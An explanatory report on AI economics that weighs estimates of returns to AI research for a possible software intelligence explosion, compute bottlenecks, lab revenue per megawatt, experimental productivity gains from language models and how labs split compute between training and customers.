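Researchers estimate r by comparing past growth in software efficiency with past growth in research effort. Forethought's best guess from such data was 1 to 4, which it lowered to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware. Later estimates come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, from Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, and from Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which also collects the earlier figures:

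| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | mainly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

All the central values are above 1, but three of the four ranges include values well below 1. Ho and Whitfill call for experiments because the data are weak and the models may be misspecified.

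A modest difference in r has large consequences. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate that if r stayed near Ho and Whitfill's central estimates and nothing else slowed progress, full automation would make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half. Davidson and Houlden, who are more cautious, think a software explosion would probably (about 60%) fit more than three years of progress into less than one, and give about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten.

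Chan and colleagues also explain why the estimates could be wrong in either direction. Most measure the efficiency of training, whereas the size of an automated workforce depends on the cost of running models. The estimates also come from years when compute was growing quickly, so some of the gains they attribute to researchers may have come from more hardware. But they mostly leave out improvements made after the main training run, and including these would raise r.

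### Whether copies can replace better models

Epoch AI's production function and the usual calculation of r both assume that enough copies of a weaker model can do the work of a better one. Tadepalli finds this implausible for research, because it implies that enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

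Tadepalli's own model divides research into tasks, only some of which AI can do. Progress then depends on how quickly AI takes over more tasks and how quickly it becomes cheaper to run on the tasks it already does. If it only becomes cheaper, the tasks that still need humans limit progress. If it only takes over more tasks, the same chips must cover more work and no extra labour becomes available. An explosion requires returns above 1 on both counts.

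Based on METR's time horizons, Tadepalli puts the returns for taking over tasks at 3.45, well above 1. The returns for efficiency, 1.07 in the table, are the annual growth rate of efficiency, 0.92, divided by that of research staff, 0.86, both in logarithmic terms. In simulations that vary all the inputs, both conditions hold 49% of the time. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since the figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Uncertainty about efficiency growth matters more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined, and published estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten.

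### Experiments as a bottleneck

A further objection is that researchers have to test their ideas, which takes compute. A million automated researchers might achieve very little if they had no spare chips for experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far thinking can replace experiments. They used the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. If it is above 1, more thinking can make up for a shortage of compute. If it is below 1, fixed compute limits research effort, however many researchers there are. In that case, an intelligence explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as software improves, and if so, human researchers could have caused one on their own.

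An analysis of 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek produced two incompatible estimates of the elasticity of substitution between research compute and thinking. The estimate was 2.58 when compute was counted directly, and −0.10 when it was measured by the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. The second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which thinking can't replace such experiments at all.

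Both estimates are highly uncertain. The labs don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every lab and year, and they acknowledge that the second estimate "could be badly wrong". Calculating compute prices differently lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the threshold.

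Forethought replies that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. It adds that automated researchers could design experiments more carefully, stop them as soon as the result is clear, and work on prompting and other methods that need little compute. Whitfill and Wu's second approach already addresses the first point. If labs use better algorithms to train more capable frontier models, a near-frontier experiment takes the same share of their compute as before.

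Small experiments may be the best way around this. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute, and scaling laws make such predictions possible. The regularity of the laws therefore helps the case for increasing returns, even though their slope is shallow. But if researchers' ability to extrapolate stays fixed, it adds only a fixed number of experiments. To escape the bottleneck in Whitfill and Wu's model, researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large models from small ones. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this question mixed.

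Training some of the largest models also currently takes three months or more. Forethought expects this to delay an explosion rather than prevent one, because developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run.

### How much AI already speeds up one lab

The most direct evidence of feedback is METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Using that guess, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Their group, the AI Futures Project, forecasts when AI will automate AI research. Even using its most aggressive model, the group had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at less than 4%.

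All of them now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028.

The 1.7 figure is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of the total acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. METR is confident, though, that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change.

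If METR is right, the effect on researchers' own speed must be much larger. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If labour and experiments contribute equally to better algorithms, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra estimates about ten times, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally report. Any such gain would be hard to get if thinking were useless without more experiments. METR's finding therefore counts against the most pessimistic version of the compute objection, unless Anthropic's experiments also grew unusually fast.

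It does not establish that r is above 1. Anthropic's compute is still growing, whereas r determines what happens when compute is fixed. A large initial speed-up is also possible whether or not r is above 1. In Forethought's example with r at 0.7, software first doubles in a month, and each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. Progress slows from the start, but software still improves about 30-fold in less than a year.

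## What revenue and productivity figures show about returns to compute

Ord acknowledged that the financial returns to AI might rise faster than the technical measures, and OpenAI has published relevant figures. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), writes that the company's revenue "directly tracks available compute". Friar measures compute by the power capacity of the data centres OpenAI uses. Revenue is annualized, which usually means the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

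| Year | Compute | Annualized revenue | Revenue per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | $2 billion | $10 million |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | $6 billion | $10 million |
| 2025 | about 1.9 gigawatts | over $20 billion | about $10.5 million |

Revenue grew 10-fold while compute grew 9.5-fold. Dividing the logarithm of 10 by the logarithm of 9.5 gives an elasticity of about 1.02, almost exactly constant returns to scale. But the 2023 compute figure of 0.2 gigawatts is rounded. The actual figure could be between 0.15 and 0.25 gigawatts, which would put the elasticity between about 1.1 and 0.9.

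The larger problem, as with METR's time horizons, is that other things changed along with compute over these years. If better algorithms tripled efficiency each year, effective compute grew about 86-fold and the elasticity of revenue to effective compute was only about 0.5. New chips also do more work per watt, so gigawatts understate the growth in compute. Demand grew too, as more people heard of chatbots and OpenAI added products, and some of that growth would have come without more compute. On the other hand, revenue understates the growth in the work that OpenAI's models do, because a dollar buys far more AI than it did in 2023.

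It is also unclear whether additional compute causes the revenue growth or results from it. Friar writes that revenue pays for the next round of compute and that OpenAI has to commit to capacity years ahead. Suppose a company always orders one megawatt for every $10 million of revenue it expects, and its forecasts are right. Its revenue per megawatt will then be $10 million every year, regardless of how much additional compute increases sales.

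Companies have good reason to plan this way. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February 2026 that reserving or building a data centre takes a year or two. He said a company that bought $1 trillion of compute a year and earned only $800 billion would go bankrupt (Ma 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*).

Friar firmly believes that more compute would have brought in customers faster. That may well be true, but it would only show that additional compute had some return, which could still have been diminishing. Steady revenue per megawatt also doesn't imply profit. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025.

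### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, and its accounts include the cost of compute. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company had revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute. *AI: Anthropic's S-1* (Parekh, 2026) reports that revenue had grown 14.7-fold over the previous year and compute costs fourfold. Applying the calculation used for OpenAI to these growth figures gives an elasticity of 1.9, which looks like strongly increasing returns.

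The result was the opposite one quarter later. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that revenue rose 46.7% while compute costs rose 77.4%, so the elasticity of revenue with respect to compute costs was 0.67. Anthropic also returned to an operating loss, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

The productivity of compute probably didn't change that much in three months. Anthropic points to $5.0 billion of compute that it bought on short-term contracts at much higher prices. If those contracts cost twice the long-term rate, and Anthropic had none the quarter before, the elasticity at long-term prices would be about 1.4 instead of 0.67. A change in the price of compute alone can therefore make returns appear decreasing rather than increasing. Competition also matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, connects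 the slower growth to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to those of OpenAI and others.

### Revenue per megawatt

The chip-industry analyst Dylan Patel estimates that Anthropic's revenue has reached as much as $50 million per megawatt, and that compute usually costs $10–15 million per megawatt (interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*).

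This looks like five times what OpenAI earned in 2025, but the two figures probably count different things. Friar's gigawatts include the compute OpenAI uses for research and training. Dylan Patel describes spending $10 on inference capacity and getting $50 of revenue, which suggests he counts only the compute that serves customers. Anthropic's accounts fit this reading. It spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) estimates that less than a third of that went to serving customers. On that estimate, each dollar of inference compute brought in more than about $5.50.

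Dylan Patel thinks the labs use about 40% of their compute for inference, so revenue of $50 million per megawatt of inference compute is $20 million per megawatt of all compute. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $1.72 per dollar of compute gives a similar $17–26 million per megawatt at the compute prices he usually cites. The increase in revenue per megawatt of all compute over OpenAI's 2025 figure is therefore about twofold rather than fivefold, and it compares two different companies.

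A rise in revenue per megawatt shows that compute has become more lucrative on average, but not that scale is the reason. Faster chips, better algorithms, and moving compute from research to customers all raise the figure for a company of any size. The figure can also stall for reasons unrelated to compute. Dylan Patel expects it to stall if safety concerns or regulation keep the labs from releasing their best models.

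It is also an average, whereas a company deciding whether to expand needs to know what the next megawatt will earn. The prices companies pay for extra capacity are a better guide. Dylan Patel reports that SpaceX has sold compute to Anthropic and Google for $25–40 million per megawatt, and the buyers presumably expect to get at least that much back. Even so, the next megawatt may be worth more than last year's simply because models have improved.

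Revenue also leaves out most of the benefit, if Dylan Patel is right that users keep more of the value than the labs do. Altman's claim was about value to society, which could be growing much faster or more slowly than any of these figures.

### Experiments on workers

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), the Yale economist Ali Merali avoided many of these problems by randomly assigning each of 300 professional translators one of 13 language models or no AI, then measuring their work. Together they completed 1,800 translation tasks from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Tasks took about ten minutes without AI. Expert graders marked the translations, and the marks determined the translators' bonuses.

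In a second paper, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) repeated the design with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Their tasks, which included revising financial reports, analysing tests and making slides, took 26 minutes on average.

Merali reports the gain for each tenfold increase in training compute. The elasticity is the base-10 logarithm of the growth factor, so if earnings rise by a factor of 1.161, their elasticity is 0.065.

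| Work | Effect of ten times the training compute | Elasticity of output per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, tasks completed | 12.3% less time | 0.057 |
| Translation, earnings including bonuses | 16.1% more per minute | 0.065 |
| Consulting, data analysis and management, tasks completed | 6.3% less time | 0.028 |

These estimates are very small. At an elasticity of 0.065, doubling a translator's earnings per minute would take about 44,000 times the training compute. The third estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Slower translators gained more, saving 21.1% of their time for each tenfold increase in compute, compared with 4.9% for faster ones.

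The elasticities describe diminishing marginal returns to a single input, training compute, with one person still working on each task. They may also be too high, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, and their effects are hard to separate. Merali assigned the models at random, but could not assign compute at random to otherwise identical models.

In the second experiment, people limited the gains from compute. When models did the analytical and writing tasks alone, their grades rose by 0.51 points out of 7 for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models scored above 6. People working with a model scored about 4.35 whichever model they had. They improved the drafts of weak models and made those of the strongest models worse. An employer would therefore have had a larger return to scale, at least in quality, from letting the best models work alone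 than from giving them to staff as assistants. Participants had only a text chatbot with limited access to tools, so the results are weak evidence about AI agents that carry out longer tasks.

Merali still projects that AI will raise US productivity by about 20% over a decade. This is compatible with a tiny elasticity because the projection assumes task times keep falling by 8% a year. Training compute was growing about sixfold a year during the period Merali studied, and algorithms were improving too, so even steeply diminishing returns could add up to a large gain.

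### Dividing compute between training and customers

Developers also have to divide their compute between training and serving customers. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that a company should devote a substantial fraction to training, "not 5%, not 95%", because of "log returns to scale".

In Amodei's simplified example, a company spends $100 billion a year on compute. Half of it serves customers and brings in $150 billion, and the other half goes into training. The company's profit is therefore $50 billion. Raising the training share to 70% would multiply training compute by only 1.4, and Amodei thinks the company might do better to spend the extra $20 billion on inference or on hiring engineers.

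The numbers support his argument. After the change, the $30 billion left for inference would bring in $90 billion at the old rate. The new model would have to earn 67% more from each unit of inference to keep revenue at $150 billion, but 1.4 times the training compute raises quality by only about 6%, according to the corrected Chinchilla formula.

Dwarkesh Patel objected that Amodei was treating the 50% as fixed. He argued that if more training speeds up progress towards what Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", a company should train more and put off making a profit. Amodei replied that he meant diminishing returns once a company is spending $50 billion a year on training. Patel answered that even "diminishing returns on a genius could be quite high".

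Epoch AI's production function, in which output is proportional to I × T^c, gives an exact answer to the question of how to split a budget. If a company spends a share s of its budget B on training, output is proportional to

(1 − s) × s^c × B^(1+c)

Output is largest when the share of compute spent on training, s, equals c/(1 + c). When c is 1, the company should spend half its compute on training, as in Amodei's example. A training share of 5% would be best only if c were about 0.05, and a share of 95% only if c were 19. Small mistakes don't lower output much. When c is 1, a training share of 70% instead of 50% lowers it by 16%.

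Under the formula, Amodei and Epoch AI can both be right. Amodei's "log returns to scale" are diminishing marginal returns to training, which can coexist with increasing returns to scale, as in the bakery example.

However, logarithmic returns, taken literally, do not support a training share near one half. If output were proportional to I × ln T, where I is inference compute and T is training compute as a multiple of the amount at which a model first becomes useful, the best training share would be 1/(1 + ln T). This share is 13% when T is 1,000 and 7% when T is a million, and it keeps falling towards the 5% that Amodei rejects. A constant share of one half requires the work done per unit of inference to grow in proportion to training compute.

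Amodei reasons from competition instead of a production function. A company that spent everything on training would have no revenue and couldn't raise money for more compute. One that spent everything on inference would fall behind its rivals and lose its customers. He concludes that the industry will settle somewhere in between, and uses an even split only as an illustration. In any given year, the split depends on customer demand, because the company has already bought the compute and does research with whatever its customers don't need.

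Actual shares are higher than in his example. Dylan Patel estimates the share for training and research together at 60% and rising, and Anthropic's accounts imply more than two thirds. The formula would give values of c between about 1.5 and 2 for these shares, but the shares are not good evidence for c because much of this compute goes into experiments for future models, and the formula covers only the model that a company is currently selling.

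### Fixed costs and the number of firms

Training also creates economies of scale, meaning the average cost per unit falls as a firm sells more. In another of Amodei's simplified examples, a model costs $1 billion to train, then brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so the firm spends 50 cents per dollar of revenue. A rival with an identical model, the same prices and half the customers would spend 75 cents, and one with a quarter of the customers would spend $1.25 and lose money.

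The larger firm has this advantage because it spreads the same training cost over more customers. The advantage would exist whatever the slope of the scaling laws, even if more compute did nothing to improve a model.

How much productivity rises with compute helps determine whether a larger model is worth training. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute costs ten times as much and saves workers 6.3% of their time, the saving Merali estimates. Moving from a $1 billion model to a $10 billion one then benefits society enough to cover the extra cost if people use it for work that costs at least $143 billion in wages. The next tenfold step requires $1.4 trillion of such work, and the one after that $14 trillion. A fourth would require $143 trillion, while Dwarkesh Patel puts all human wages at around $50 trillion a year. On these assumptions, large markets can justify very large training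 costs despite diminishing returns, but only for a few more steps. The calculation would change if AI could do whole jobs alone.

Amodei expects three or four firms to dominate, as in cloud computing, because entry takes enormous capital and rare expertise. A new entrant would also lower the profits it hoped to share. He doesn't expect a monopoly, because different models are good at different things and AI lacks the network effects that helped Facebook. He thinks competition among so few firms would leave them with moderate profits instead of none.

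Dwarkesh Patel is less sure that entry will stay expensive, because AI research depends heavily on intellectual work, which AI could make abundant, and new algorithms already spread quickly between companies. Amodei grants that if models learn to build other models, the leading AI firms might lose their advantage, as might many firms outside AI.

The evidence on rivals is mixed. Dylan Patel says the leading Chinese labs, apart from ByteDance, have at most 100–200 megawatts of compute each, while Anthropic will have more than 5,000 by the end of 2026. Yet he doesn't think their models are far behind, given how little compute they have. The scaling laws help to explain this, because returns to compute diminish so steeply that a lab with a forty-ninth of the training compute can still reach half the quality.

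The final training run may not be the main barrier for rivals either. Dylan Patel estimates that the final run for Anthropic's Mythos model used less than 200 megawatts for about two months, which would cost at most about $500 million at his usual prices. He thinks the labs use five times as much compute for research as for developing the models they release. Rivals can learn from some of that research without paying for it. Companies that run open-weight models, which anyone can download, don't pay for training, and he says they can easily earn more than their compute costs.

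Having a slightly better model seems to be worth a lot. Dylan Patel says that the leading labs earn far more per megawatt than anyone else, so they can outbid other buyers of compute. He expects OpenAI and Anthropic to be taking half of the world's new AI compute by the end of 2027. This supports Amodei's prediction of a few large firms, but only if the leading labs stay ahead. As Dwarkesh Patel pointed out to Amodei, the quality of the alternatives limits a lab's profit margin.
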